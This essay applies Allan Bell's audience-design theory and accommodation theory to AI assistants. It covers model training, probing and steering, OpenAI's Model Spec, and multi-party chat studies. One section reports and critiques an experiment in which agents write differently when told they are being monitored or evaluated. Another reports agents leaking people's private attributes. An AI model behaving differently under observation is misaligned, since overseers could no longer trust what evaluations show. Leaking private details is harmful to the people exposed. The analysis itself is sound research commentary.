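# Audience design and how AI assistants fit their speech to the listener

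## How people fit their speech to their listeners

Audience design is the theory that people choose their style of speech mainly in response to their listeners. The New Zealand linguist Allan Bell proposed it in *Language style as audience design* (1984) to explain why one person pronounces the same word differently in different conversations. The theory is now also relevant to AI assistants, which talk to a great many people and can word every reply differently.

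Suppose two people ask an assistant why they should avoid ibuprofen while taking ramipril, a common blood-pressure drug. One is a retired bus driver with a new prescription. A good answer tells him that ibuprofen can raise his blood pressure again and that the two drugs together can strain his kidneys, so he should ask his pharmacist about another painkiller. The other is a pharmacy student revising for an exam, who needs the mechanism. Ibuprofen blocks the prostaglandins that help keep open the small artery feeding the kidney's filter, and ramipril relaxes the vessel that drains it, so both drugs lower the pressure in the filter. The two answers use almost entirely different words to give the same warning. Anyone who builds or uses an assistant has to consider which parts of an answer should change with the listener and which should not. Since the 1960s, linguists and psychologists have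 studied how people make these adjustments when they talk to each other.

### Attention or audience

Before Bell, most researchers on style followed William Labov, who interviewed residents of New York's Lower East Side in the 1960s. Labov took each speaker through a series of tasks: open conversation, direct questions, a passage to read aloud, a list of words, and finally pairs of words that differ in a single sound. Their speech grew steadily more standard from one task to the next. He argued that people talk more formally the more closely they monitor their own speech. Wolfram and Schilling (2015), in *Dialects and Style*, accept that the pattern holds up well inside such interviews, but they point out that the tasks differ in more than attention, since some of the "casual" speech was addressed to a family member who was in the room.

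Bell reexamined the experiment that supporters of the attention view cited most. The psychologist George Mahl had played white noise through headphones so that people could not hear themselves speak, and in some conditions he also turned them away from the interviewer. Labov had counted how often one of Mahl's speakers used the standard consonant in words like *them*, rather than the nonstandard *dem*. Bell added the consonant in words like *through*, estimating the numbers from the published figures.

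| Condition | Standard consonant in *them* words | Standard consonant in *through* words |
|---|---|---|
| Facing interviewer, no noise | 82% | 96% |
| Facing interviewer, noise | 69% | 86% |
| Facing away, no noise | 78% | 72% |
| Facing away, noise | 65% | 77% |

In *them* words, the noise lowered use of the standard form by 13 percentage points and turning away lowered it by only 4, as the attention view predicts. In *through* words, turning away had the larger average effect. It lowered use of the standard form by 24 points without the noise and 9 points with it, while the noise lowered it by 10 points when the speaker faced the interviewer and raised it by 5 when he did not. Bell concluded that losing sight of the interviewer mattered more, on balance, than losing the sound of one's own voice. The averages across both consonants roughly support this, at about 10 points for turning away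 and 8 for the noise, but they come from one speaker, and the two consonants showed opposite patterns. The reanalysis does more to remove the best support for the attention view than to establish a rival.

There are better reasons to doubt that attention explains style. One is that people can attend closely to informal speech. Wolfram and Schilling report that residents of Ocracoke, an island in North Carolina, perform an exaggerated local accent for tourists ("hoi toid" for "high tide") that is far less standard than their relaxed conversation. Another is that when attention and formality do rise together, something has to cause the attention. Bell cites experiments in which people paid more attention, and spoke more formally, when they believed the listener was their social superior. He therefore accepted attention as a mechanism through which a listener can affect style, but denied that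 it was the cause.

Bell's own evidence came from radio news in Auckland, which he recorded as a doctoral student. He recounts in *The Guidebook to Sociolinguistics* that two of the stations shared an organisation, studios and a pool of newsreaders. YA was the national station, with a higher-status audience, and ZB was a local community station. He measured how often newsreaders voiced the *t* between vowels, making *writer* sound like *rider*. In New Zealand, this pronunciation is more informal and sounds more American. All four newsreaders he compared used it more on ZB than on YA. The audience differed between the stations, but the speaker, the kind of text, the room and presumably the degree of attention were the same.

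That argument works by elimination, so it is only as strong as the list of explanations it rules out. Bell himself also pointed out that the YA newsreaders were moving towards Received Pronunciation, the prestige accent of England, which their listeners didn't speak but regarded as the proper way to read the news. So the best-known case of audience design shows speakers meeting their audience's expectations rather than copying its speech.

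The classic example of a speaker moving towards her listeners' own speech is an assistant in a Cardiff travel agency. Nikolas Coupland recorded her serving clients of different social classes and measured the same features in her speech and theirs. Professionals used the voiced *t* 0 percent of the time, and unskilled workers 80 percent. The assistant's use ranged from 12 percent with clients in the second-highest class to 67 percent with unskilled workers, though with professionals, the highest class, it was 26 percent. Bell reworked Coupland's numbers to see how her speech to clients of the five other classes differed from her speech to clients of her own class. Across four features, this gave twenty cases. She moved towards the client's speech in twelve, moved away from it in four, and went beyond the client's own level in four.

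With clients from the three classes below her own, the salesperson shifted her speech about 55 percent of the way to the client's level, on average. She barely shifted with clients from the two classes above, and half of those small shifts went away from the client's level. Bell remarks that a salesperson has strong reasons to win people over, so her case is probably near the upper limit of how much listeners can influence a speaker. Her baseline was itself speech to a client, so it is also hard to say what she was shifting from.

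### Where styles come from

The style axiom in Bell's theory is that variation within one person's speech derives from the variation between people. This is his explanation for why a voiced *t* suits one listener better than another. When a group talks in a certain way, others form opinions of the group, and then of its way of talking. Once people have such an opinion of a feature, any speaker can use more or less of it to suit the listener.

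Two predictions follow. First, speakers should shift a feature only if it already differs between groups, though some features that differ between groups should not shift, because nobody has formed an opinion of them yet. Second, the shift within one speaker should be smaller than the difference between groups, since people approach their listeners' speech without quite matching it. Peter Trudgill's interviews in Norwich fit both predictions. Trudgill later measured his own speech as the interviewer. His ten informants used a glottal stop for *t* in words like *butter* between 8 and 100 percent of the time, and his own use rose and fell with theirs, from 30 to 98 percent. The informants also pronounced one vowel very differently from one another, but none of them adjusted it to the occasion, and neither did Trudgill.

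The limit on the size of style shifts has exceptions. In one study of Tehran Persian, speakers shifted a vowel by 94 points between styles, while social groups differed by at most 17 points. Bell suggested that ritual courtesy in Iran might produce extreme deference to the listener, and therefore extreme shifts. He expected something similar in Japanese and Javanese. This explanation still attributes the shifts to the listener, but it makes the limit a strong regularity in the mostly Western communities that linguists had measured by 1984, not a general law.

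Bell argued that topic and setting also affect speech through the listeners people associate with them. In his account, people talk more formally about education or work because they shift as if a teacher or employer were listening. The Cardiff assistant's rate of *h*-dropping changed by 25 points when she turned from work to other subjects with her colleagues, compared with 32 points across her whole range of clients. The evidence for this idea is mixed, and Bell later listed it among the more tentative parts of the model.

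### Four kinds of listener, and one who is absent

Often more than one person is listening. Bell sorted listeners by whether the speaker knows they are there, accepts them as taking part (he called such listeners *ratified*), and is talking to them.

| Role | Known | Ratified | Addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | yes | yes | yes |
| Auditor | yes | yes | no |
| Overhearer | yes | no | no |
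| Eavesdropper | no | no | no |

He predicted that each role would affect style less than the one above it. Eavesdroppers cannot affect style, because the speaker does not know about them.

Some studies have measured how addressees and auditors affect speech. Derek Bickerton recorded a creole speaker in Hawaii, nicknamed Sailor. When Sailor talked to Bickerton instead of to a friend, three features of his grammar moved towards standard English by an average of 62 points. When Bickerton only sat in on a group of Sailor's friends, they moved by 29. A Swedish study of twelve features found shifts of 28 points when a stranger was the addressee and 12 when a stranger was an auditor. In a Northern Irish village, two speakers changed their *-ing* endings when an English outsider was only listening, but barely changed two vowels that they did change when speaking to him directly. Bell wondered whether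 each step outwards might halve the effect, but he called this "pure supposition", and it is still a guess based on a handful of speakers.

Bell's evidence on overhearers came from individual incidents rather than counts, and the outcomes differed. In the Austrian town of Oberwart, a group of bilinguals at an inn switched from Hungarian to German when people at a nearby table asked them to. In East Sutherland in Scotland, Gaelic speakers in a bar refused a similar request to switch to English.

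His fullest example of a speaker misjudging overhearers is Jimmy Carter's interview with *Playboy* during the 1976 presidential campaign. As the interviewer was leaving, Carter made some remarks about lust, designed for the interviewer (the addressee) and the magazine's readers (the auditors). His language suited the interviewer and probably the readers, but the rest of the electorate (the overhearers) heard about it too, and many voters thought it unfit for a candidate.

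Some speakers also fit their speech to the listener they expect rather than the one in front of them. Labov asked salespeople in three New York department stores a question whose answer showed whether they pronounced their *r*s. The stores differed on this twice as much as the age or racial groups did, although every salesperson was answering the same man. Bell argued that staff have no time to size up the customer in such a short encounter, so they speak to the one they expect, which produces a house style. A longer conversation would let them adjust, and he supposed that the Cardiff assistant also greeted all her clients in much the same way before adapting her speech to each one.

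Speakers sometimes shift their style away from the person listening and towards an absent group they want to identify with. Bell called the members of such a group referees and the shift *referee design*. The group may be the speaker's own. Most of the boys Jenny Cheshire recorded in Reading, England, spoke more standard English to a teacher than to their friends. But one boy who hated school did not shift on a key feature, and another, just back from months of truancy, used far more nonstandard forms with the teacher than he did elsewhere. Speakers may also shift towards a group they do not belong to, as when British pop singers take on American accents. Their imitation is inaccurate, but a few American-sounding vowels and *r*s are enough to bring America to mind for a British audience.

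### Accommodation theory

While Bell was working on radio news, the Welsh social psychologist Howard Giles and his colleagues were already building a parallel theory based on speakers' motives. *Accommodation* means adjusting one's speech to the person one is talking to. *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Gallois, Ogay and Giles, 2005) defines three things a speaker can do. *Convergence* is becoming more like the other person, *divergence* is accentuating the difference, and *maintenance* is carrying on in one's own way, however the other person talks.

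Researchers first explained convergence as a way to win approval, because people tend to like those who resemble them. They explained divergence as a way to keep distance, since speakers who feel that their group is at stake in a conversation can mark the boundary by sounding different. Giles's group soon added that people also converge to make themselves easier to understand, a motive unrelated to liking or loyalty. Divergence can also help a conversation. A therapist may talk less so that the patient talks more, and a foreign speaker may exaggerate an accent so that the listener attributes a blunder to unfamiliarity with the language rather than to rudeness.

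How people react to convergence depends on the situation and on why they think the speaker is doing it. Gallois and colleagues describe experiments in which listeners responded warmly to a speaker's convergence when they thought the speaker wanted to break down cultural barriers, but not when they thought the situation had forced it. In a job interview, keeping to the expected style mattered more than matching the interviewer. Doctors and patients may both prefer to keep sounding different from each other.

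Speakers can also adjust too much or too little. Giles and Gardikiotis (2025), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, use *over-accommodation* for adjustment that the listener perceives as going beyond what he or she wants, such as slow speech and simple words for an older person who needs neither, and *under-accommodation* for adjustment that falls short. Both definitions depend on the listener's judgement, so the same sentence can be patronising to one person and considerate to another. The two errors may not be equally serious when a machine makes them. Giles and Gardikiotis cite an experiment by Edwards and colleagues in which people rated over-accommodating social robots more favourably than under-accommodating ones, perhaps because too much adjustment at least looks like effort. One experiment with robots is limited evidence, and a listener who feels talked down to every day may judge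 differently.

A more serious difficulty is that speakers often adapt to a listener they have mostly imagined. In pairs of unequal status, high-status speakers slowed down and made their accents less standard, while low-status speakers sped up and made theirs more standard. Both believed they were converging, but their measured speech diverged because the low-status speakers were imitating a stereotype of how important people talk. Bell describes a clearer example, in which Leslie Beebe had Thai speakers talk to two native speakers of standard Thai, one ethnically Thai and the other ethnically Chinese. With the Chinese listener, the speakers responded to the listener's appearance and shifted towards Chinese-influenced vowels, which that listener did not use.

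Bell thought speakers probably respond to three things: the listener's personal characteristics, the general level of the listener's speech, and the listener's exact rate of using particular features. Beebe's result shows that personal characteristics alone are enough to change how someone speaks. No one has cleanly separated the effects of the other two.

### Register, common ground and being understood

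People often use "style" to mean either a variety or a register. A *variety* is any form of a language that a group shares, standard or not. A *register* is the kind of language that goes with a situation and a purpose, such as legal prose or baby talk, to use Wolfram and Schilling's examples. The pharmacy student and the bus driver might share a dialect and still want different registers. Wolfram and Schilling note that the line between register and dialect can blur. For example, a speaker of African American English who becomes more formal may feel that both are changing.

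*Common ground* is what speaker and listener both know and know that they share. The psychologists Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference*, identify three sources of it. The first is a shared community, so two Parisians can take for granted whatever every Parisian knows. The second is shared experience, such as having seen the same film or the same stranger. The third is the conversation itself, since everyone taking part can refer back to what has been mentioned. Common ground grows as people talk, and Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, hold that speakers and listeners have to update it moment by moment.

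Clark and Murphy used the phrase "audience design" two years before Bell did, but for a different problem. Bell asked why a speaker picks one of several ways of saying the same thing when the listener would understand any of them, such as *writer* with or without a voiced *t*. Clark and Murphy studied how a speaker can say something that a particular listener will be able to work out, and how the listener does it. For example, "the man you met yesterday" may fit a dozen people, and the listener can identify the right one only by reasoning that the speaker must mean the one meeting they both know about.

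Listeners seem to work out what a speaker means partly from what the speaker expects them to know. In one experiment that Clark and Murphy describe, a researcher showed Stanford students a photograph of President Reagan beside his budget director, David Stockman, whose face far fewer people knew. When he asked "You know who this man is, don't you?", the students named Reagan. When he asked whether they had any idea who "this man" was, only two of twenty thought he meant Reagan. Both questions used the words "this man", but the researcher seemed to expect the students to know more in the first. Separate experiments have tested how well speakers keep track of what a listener knows.

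People usually say "the dog" and not "the spaniel", because the narrower word suggests that the breed matters. A speaker who gives more detail than the listener needs wastes time and also risks misleading the listener, who will look for a reason for the detail.

Bell's question about style and Clark and Murphy's about understanding overlap when the choice is between whole languages. A speaker who keeps using Gaelic in front of someone who doesn't know it is making a choice of style that also shuts that person out. Bell notes that in East Sutherland, any number of bilinguals would switch to English when a single English speaker joined them. Most of the time, though, the two questions are separate, and an adjustment can succeed in one respect but not the other. For example, an assistant might match a user's slang perfectly and still explain a drug interaction in terms the user cannot follow.

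### The objection from identity

Nikolas Coupland, whose Cardiff recordings supplied some of Bell's best evidence, became one of his most thorough critics. Bell counts eight challenges in Coupland's 2007 book on style. The main one is that audience design gives too much weight to the listener and too little to the speaker. People use style to present themselves, and the identity they present need not change with the listener. Penelope Eckert found that teenagers at a high school near Detroit used vowels to mark themselves as "jocks", who embraced school life, or "burnouts", who looked to the city instead. Their vowels correlated more closely with their group than with their parents' class.

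Bell's 1984 paper covered this under the name "referee design" but treated it as secondary. Speakers usually responded to their audience, and turned to absent groups when they wanted to redefine the situation. This left no way to tell where one stopped and the other began. In 2001 he revised the theory, arguing that referee design is always present. Speakers constantly position themselves towards their own group and other groups while designing their talk for the people in front of them. He still held that the expressive use of a style depends on its ordinary use. An American accent, for example, can suggest America only because Americans regularly talk that way. In *A Brief History of Style, and its Contribution to 21st-century Sociolinguistic Theory*, Bell argues that the field had by then swung too far towards free self-expression and that a good theory needs the social constraints as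 well.

The revision makes the theory truer to how people talk but harder to test. John Rickford and Faye McNair-Knox had applied the original version to an African American teenager they called Foxy Boston, whom interviewers recorded several times between 1986 and 1992. As the theory predicts, she generally used more features of African American Vernacular English with two African American interviewers than with a white one. In one session with the African American pair, however, she used unexpectedly few. She was attending a mostly white high school at the time and had been through programmes that promoted standard English, so perhaps she had absent speakers of standard English in mind. Wolfram and Schilling treat the episode as showing that both halves of the model are needed. It could equally be a warning that almost any result will fit the theory if researchers can invoke an absent group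 whenever the present audience fails to explain a style. Bell had conceded in 1984 that researchers can interpret such shifts but not predict them.

Childhood, friends and ambition shape how a person talks before they meet a particular listener, and some of that manner stays the same whoever is listening. An AI assistant also has a default manner, which comes from its training.

### How a chat model acquires its manner

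A chat assistant is a language model, a large neural network that takes text as input and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers usually make one in three stages.

In the first, *pretraining*, developers run the network over an enormous amount of text and, after each prediction, adjust its internal weights to make the actual next token a little more probable. In symbols, they minimise the average of −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens). To predict well, the network must learn which features of writing tend to occur together. A page that begins in legal English tends to continue in legal English, and a question full of beginner's mistakes tends to attract a certain kind of reply. At this point the model can continue text but does not yet reliably answer the person writing to it.

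The next stage is *instruction tuning*. Developers train the model further on example requests paired with good replies, written by people or other models, until it answers in the role of an assistant. *Preference optimisation* follows. Human raters, or a model standing in for them, compare two replies to the same request and mark the better one, and training makes the model more likely to produce replies like the preferred ones. Some methods first fit a separate scoring model to the comparisons and then train the assistant to score well, while others train on the pairs directly. The model learns the raters' preferences in tone, length and agreeableness as well as in substance. Developers also train many recent models heavily with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. This training rewards correct answers more than any particular way of talking.

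Researchers can also examine the finished model's *activations*, the long list of numbers that each layer of the network produces for every token. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property from these numbers, such as whether the user is a child or an adult. To build this probe, a researcher collects activations from conversations where the answer is known, treats each list as a vector *h*, and fits a set of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w*·*h* + *b* is positive for adults and negative for children. If the probe then does well on conversations that were not used to fit it, the activations contain information about the user's age in an easily readable form. This does not show that the model uses the information when it writes its reply.

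Researchers can investigate that question more directly by intervening with a *steering vector*. They find a direction *v* in the activations that goes with some property, often by subtracting the average activation over informal texts from the average over formal ones. While the model is writing, they add a multiple of that direction at one or more layers, replacing *h* with *h* + α*v*. If the output becomes more formal as α rises, and less formal when α is negative, the direction does influence the style. A large enough α will turn any output into nonsense, and a direction meant for formality may change other properties too, so careful experimenters check what else has changed.

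## Who counts as an assistant's audience

A person speaking in a room can usually see who else is there, but a language model has only its *context*, the text (and sometimes images or sound) that it receives before it writes a reply. The context normally includes the user's messages and a *system prompt*, instructions that the business running the service writes in advance. It may also include files, output from other programs and notes on earlier conversations. People can affect the wording of a reply only if the context contains some sign of them or if training has already adapted the model's style to people like them.

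Bell's four roles fit well when one person chats with an assistant and nobody else will see the reply, but many uses involve more parties.

| Party | Closest role in Bell's scheme | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Addressee | The user may want the text for somebody else |
| Other people in a shared chat | Auditors, and addressees when the assistant answers them | The context may not show who is talking to whom |
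| The business that configured the assistant | Auditor, if it reads the conversations | It affects style by giving instructions, whether or not it listens |
| The reader of a text the assistant drafts | Addressee of that text | The reader is absent from the chat, and the text goes out in the user's name |
| Other software | Addressee | A program has no social opinion of a style |
| Evaluators and monitors | Overhearers if the context mentions them, eavesdroppers if it does not | Some of them shaped the model's style during training |

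The business that deploys an assistant is hard to place in Bell's scheme because the scheme sorts listeners, and a bank that tells its assistant to be brief and formal may never read the conversations. The bank's influence is closer to that of the house style in the New York department stores, so it makes more sense to count the bank as part of the speaker.

Assistants also address software, often by writing database queries or data in a fixed format. One misplaced bracket can make the receiving program reject everything, so Clark and Murphy's question about understanding matters a great deal, while Bell's question about style hardly arises. Another language model can handle many phrasings but may respond differently to each, so style matters again, though not because of how a social group regards it.

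Evaluators are the hardest group to fit into the scheme, because some of them affect style even though they would count as eavesdroppers. The raters who compare replies during preference optimisation never appear in a user's conversation, and nothing in the context points to them, yet their preferences influence the tone of the replies. They are more like the parents and teachers who shaped a speaker's habits than current listeners.

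### A letter to a landlord

Suppose a user types, "hey can u write smth to my landlord, boilers been broke 2 wks n hes ignoring my txts". The user is the addressee of anything the assistant writes in the chat, such as a question about when the boiler failed, but the landlord is the addressee of the letter. The spelling of the request is evidence of how this user types to an assistant, but it is almost no help in deciding how to write to the landlord. An assistant that copies "u" and "n" into the letter is fitting its style to the user instead of the landlord.

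The assistant should include the facts from the request in the letter, namely the boiler, the two weeks and the unanswered texts. It should choose most of the style to suit the landlord and the letter's purpose, so the draft needs standard spelling, dates and a clear request for a repair.

The letter's style should still partly suit the user, because it goes out in the user's name. A landlord who has had friendly texts from a tenant for three years may take a page of legal English as a threat, or guess that the tenant did not write it. The tenant also has to check the letter before sending it, which is difficult if it contains unfamiliar terms. The letter should probably resemble the tenant's own formal writing, but a casual request gives little evidence of how the tenant writes formally. The assistant can reasonably start with a plain draft and offer to make it firmer or friendlier.

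If the dispute goes to court, a judge may also read the letter meant for the landlord, much as the wider electorate heard remarks Jimmy Carter had designed for *Playboy*. A careful drafter allows for this by giving dates and leaving out insults.

### Developers' rules on whom a model serves

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which the company revised on 29 October 2026, describes how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that models need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the division of authority. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within both. When two instructions conflict, a *chain of command* determines which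 one applies. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the old and new versions and finds this chain essentially unchanged from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025).

A user normally has a place both in the chain of command, which ranks the people who may give instructions, and in Bell's roles, which classify listeners. The landlord is the addressee of the letter but has no authority over what the model writes, while OpenAI has the most authority but is usually not part of the audience. The landlord's interests still matter, because one of the Spec's five values is care, which Newsroom America summarises as attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms.

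OpenAI does not want its models to settle such conflicts by pursuing humanity's benefit on their own initiative. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that training models to obey only the instructions OpenAI thought good for society would mean making moral judgments at a very broad level. The company prefers a model that follows the chain of command even when some people would disagree with the result.

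A new part of OpenAI's Model Spec covers how a model should use what it knows about a user. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes its guidance that a model should not use context "merely because it is available". The model should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is outdated, misread or disclosed to the wrong audience. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) recounts the Spec's example of a user who has told the model that she is pregnant and later asks for a message to her colleagues about changing restaurant. The message must not mention the pregnancy. The principle, which OpenAI calls *contextual integrity*, is that information appropriate in a private reply may be out of place in an email or a shared document.

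This is the same problem as the landlord case, but with information instead of style. The example is easy, though, because the colleagues can change restaurant without knowing why. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers and give little help with difficult cases. A harder case would be a pregnant tenant with no heating, whose pregnancy might make the landlord act faster. According to Cornelißen, when a matter is unclear or sensitive, the Spec directs the model to state its assumption or ask. The assistant can ask the tenant in the chat whether to mention her pregnancy, since only she reads it.

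OpenAI also retired most of its detailed guidance on style, and its models are now supposed to adapt to what people prefer. Two of the rules Cornelißen describes limit this adaptation. A request for one occasion does not become a standing preference unless the user says so, and a preference the model has inferred never overrides an explicit instruction from the same or a higher level of authority. So a tenant who asks for a formal letter has not asked for formal conversation afterwards. If he explicitly asks for the letter in his own spelling, he can have it, even though copying his spelling unasked would be a mistake.

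A user may also want a letter that will harm him. The Spec's example, which Mowshowitz quotes, is an angry email that the user might later regret. The model can point out the likely consequences, but should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually want as a decision he has already made. So the assistant might warn the tenant that an insulting letter could delay the repair, but still help him write it if he insists.

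Mowshowitz contrasts the principles and rules of action in OpenAI's Model Spec with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. Neither kind of document shows how a model behaves, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

### Conversations with several people

In a group, an assistant has to work out whether anyone is talking to it. If it gets this wrong, it will either interrupt other people or ignore a question. Bell mostly didn't have to deal with this problem, because he described listeners from the speaker's side, and speakers generally know whom they are addressing.

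*Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki, 2026) studied the problem using simulated conversations in a virtual room. Each of the 40 sessions had 30 turns and involved two characters and an AI agent. A program chose the addressee of every turn, and a language model then wrote the words. In 22 turns per session the wording made the addressee clear. The other eight were deliberately ambiguous, such as "What are the most critical success factors for this project?", which could be a question for a colleague or for the agent. The researchers tested three fairly small models whose weights anyone can download, and varied whether the prompt stated which way each character was facing.

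Qwen3.6 and Mistral Small 3.2 responded correctly on about 99 percent of the clear turns, either by answering or by staying silent. Nemotron 3 answered 62 percent of the remarks that one character had plainly made to the other, including "Fair enough, Robin, let's lock down those milestones". The researchers left Nemotron 3 out of the later analysis. The other two models gave these results on the ambiguous turns, where guessing would score 50 percent.

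| Model | Where the speaker faced | Correct without direction | Correct with direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | The chosen addressee | 56.0% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.6 | The other party | 55.0% | 9.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | The chosen addressee | 70.0% | 96.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | The other party | 62.5% | 11.7% |

An accuracy of 9 percent does not clearly mean the models were wrong to follow the speaker's direction. If Tom looks at Robin and asks a question that either Robin or the agent could answer, most people would assume he is asking Robin. The "correct" answer existed only in the program's plan. The experiment shows that these models relied almost entirely on direction when the wording was ambiguous. It cannot show whether they would also follow direction against clear wording, because direction and the "correct" answer conflicted only on ambiguous turns. The researchers also warned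 Qwen3.6 that direction could mislead. This reduced its reliance on direction only modestly, which is not very surprising because the warning gave it no better cue to use.

Al-Ratrout and colleagues cite a benchmark of real, recorded three-person conversations in which GPT-4o, a much older model, identified the addressee 80.9 percent of the time, compared with 80.6 percent for always choosing the most common answer. When the benchmark's makers added estimates from the video of where people were looking, accuracy fell to 75.2 percent, either because the estimates were poor or because the model used them badly.

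The same simulated sessions tested what an agent reveals about one person to another. Each character had eight personal attributes, such as diet, budget and alcohol use, only four of which came up in the conversation. The rest appeared only in a profile. When one character asked about the other, giving the agent both profiles improved its answers about the right person. It also led the agent to use attributes that the person had never mentioned, in up to 45.3 percent of one model's answers. If Tom asked where to take Robin for dinner, such an agent might reveal that Robin does not drink. Instructing the agent to protect privacy reduced the problem, but the strictest wording also made it refuse questions whose answers had already come up in the conversation.

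Only the four attributes that Robin mentioned are common ground for everyone in the room, although all eight are in the same prompt. To avoid the leak, an agent has to keep track of who knows each fact, and a prompt that only lists the facts does not include that information. The characters were synthetic and the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the 45 percent figure is a poor estimate for the strongest current assistants.

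### Does being watched change a model's style?

Evaluators matter to style only if a model writes differently for them. A model might do so if a task looks like an unannounced test. Mowshowitz reports that the new Spec directs GPT to treat side effects as real even when a task shows signs of being an evaluation.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, studied how AI agents respond to being told who is watching them, and interpreted the results through Bell's framework. They ran 100 debates on whether artificial intelligence is conscious, each with four GPT-5.2 agents exchanging messages for ten rounds. The system prompts differed only in a notice about who was watching, and each of the five notices appeared in 20 debates.

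The main measure was the *type-token ratio*, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. The researchers calculated how much it rose between the first round and the last.

| Notice to the agents | Average rise in type-token ratio | Average message length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating you | 24.9% | 1,205 |
| You are being monitored and evaluated (no institution named) | 24.2% | 1,208 |
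| An automated AI system is monitoring and evaluating you | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is observing you | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| University researchers are your audience but are not monitoring you | 17.7% | 1,239 |

If the notices had no effect, vocabulary would differ at least this much between the five groups about 3 percent of the time (*F*(4, 94) = 2.79, *p* = .031). After correction for multiple comparisons, only the groups with university researchers monitoring and with a passive audience differed reliably from each other (*p* = .034). Neither differed reliably from the debates with no observers. The evidence that messages were longer with a passive audience is much stronger (*p* < .001 against every other group), although the difference is only about 3 percent.

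Covas and Hidalgo Toledo treat the monitoring researchers as addressees and the passive audience as auditors, and they take the larger rise under monitoring as support for Bell's theory. But the agents were writing to one another, so the other debaters were the addressees. Researchers who monitor a debate without joining it are closer to overhearers. The passive audience fits the auditor role better, since the notice called them the intended audience. Under these roles, Bell's theory would predict a bigger shift for the audience than for the monitors. The results for message length fit that prediction, but those for vocabulary don't. The experiment is a weak test of the theory if either outcome can match it under some choice of roles.

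The vocabulary measure, the type-token ratio, tends to fall as a text gets longer because longer texts repeat more words. The researchers compared the first round with the last, so changes in message length during the debates could have affected the result. If messages shrank more under one notice than another, the ratio would rise more there even if the agents' vocabulary stayed the same. The 3 percent difference in average length is probably too small to explain the gap of seven percentage points, but it doesn't show how much length changed between those rounds. Because the ratio depends on length, the researchers' claim that vocabulary and length are independent effects is also doubtful.

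They also conclude that human observers affect a model more than automated ones do. That conclusion rests on a gap of two to three points, while individual debates within a group typically varied by five to nine points around their average. The group with the AI monitor did not differ reliably from any other group. The notice about university researchers also told the agents that their "ethical alignment" and their representation of their own nature were under evaluation. In a debate about AI consciousness, this wording may change the topics the agents write about as well as the audience they write for.

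A reported replication adds less confidence than it should. The researchers ran four notices twice. For three of them, both runs gave the same average rise to the nearest tenth of a percentage point, and for the fourth the averages differed by half a point. With 20 debates in each run and this much variation between debates, independent averages would typically differ by about two points. The paper doesn't explain the close agreement.

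The researchers also read the messages and found that the monitored agents made the same arguments as the unmonitored ones but organised them with more numbered points and bold headings. Those features are easy to count and avoid the problem with the type-token ratio. A better test of whether an observer changes a model's style would be to count them across several models and topics, using notices that differ only in who they say is listening.

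## How a language model infers who it is talking to

Users rarely tell an assistant everything that would help it choose its words. A retired bus driver who asks about ibuprofen and ramipril may not mention his old job, his age or how much he knows about kidneys. The assistant has to infer these from cues in its context.

| Cue | Example | What it might suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Stated facts | "I used to drive a bus" | Occupation, and probably no medical training |
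| Wording | "water tablets" instead of "diuretics" | How well the user knows medical terms |
| Topic | A question about prostaglandins | A student or a health worker |
| Errors | "ibuprofin", or a missing "the" | Haste, dyslexia or a second language |
| Memory of earlier chats | A note that the user is revising for an exam | The user's purpose, if the note is still true |
| Account and file details | An e-mail address or a folder name | An employer, and sometimes a particular person |

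These cues vary a lot in strength. "I'm a pharmacy student" establishes the user's background unless the user is lying, but a hurried doctor could also misspell ibuprofen as "ibuprofin". Topic is especially unreliable because people ask questions on behalf of others. The driver, for example, may ask about prostaglandins because his daughter has an exam.

### From cue to reply

Suppose the driver types "can i take ibuprofin with my blood pressure tablets". In every layer, *attention* lets each token's activations take in information from the tokens before it. By the end of the message, the activations combine information about the drug, the misspelling and the phrase "my blood pressure tablets". In the model's training data, plain questions tended to get plain answers, so "It can raise your blood pressure" becomes more likely than a sentence about prostaglandins. The model picks a token, adds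 it to the context and repeats.

The model could do all this without representing the driver as a kind of person, because plain wording could lead directly to a plain answer. Alternatively, the activations could encode something like "this user has no medical training", which could then affect many later choices, including some unrelated to the original wording. An *implicit user model* is what a language model's internal state encodes about the person it is talking to. If models have one, a wrong guess about the user can affect later answers on other subjects. For example, a misspelled question about tablets might lead to a simplified answer about mortgages ten minutes later.

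To show that a language model infers who it is talking to and uses that inference, researchers need evidence that its activations contain more about the user than the words of the conversation do, and that this information changes the reply.

### Reading age, gender, education and income

The best-known study of how a language model infers who it is talking to is now mostly of historical interest. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined LLaMa2Chat-13B, an early open chat model. The researchers had this model and GPT-3.5 write thousands of conversations in which the user had a known age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. After each conversation they added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" and trained linear probes to predict the user's category from the model's activations at the last token.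 The probes picked the right category for 94 to 98 percent of the conversations held out from training.

To steer the model's replies, the researchers then trained a second set of probes on the activations at the end of the user's last message, where the model is about to answer. They added the directions these probes found to the activations in ten of the model's layers. For each trait, they asked the model 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They then gave GPT-4 pairs of replies steered in opposite directions, and it correctly identified which was which in 93 to 100 percent of the pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

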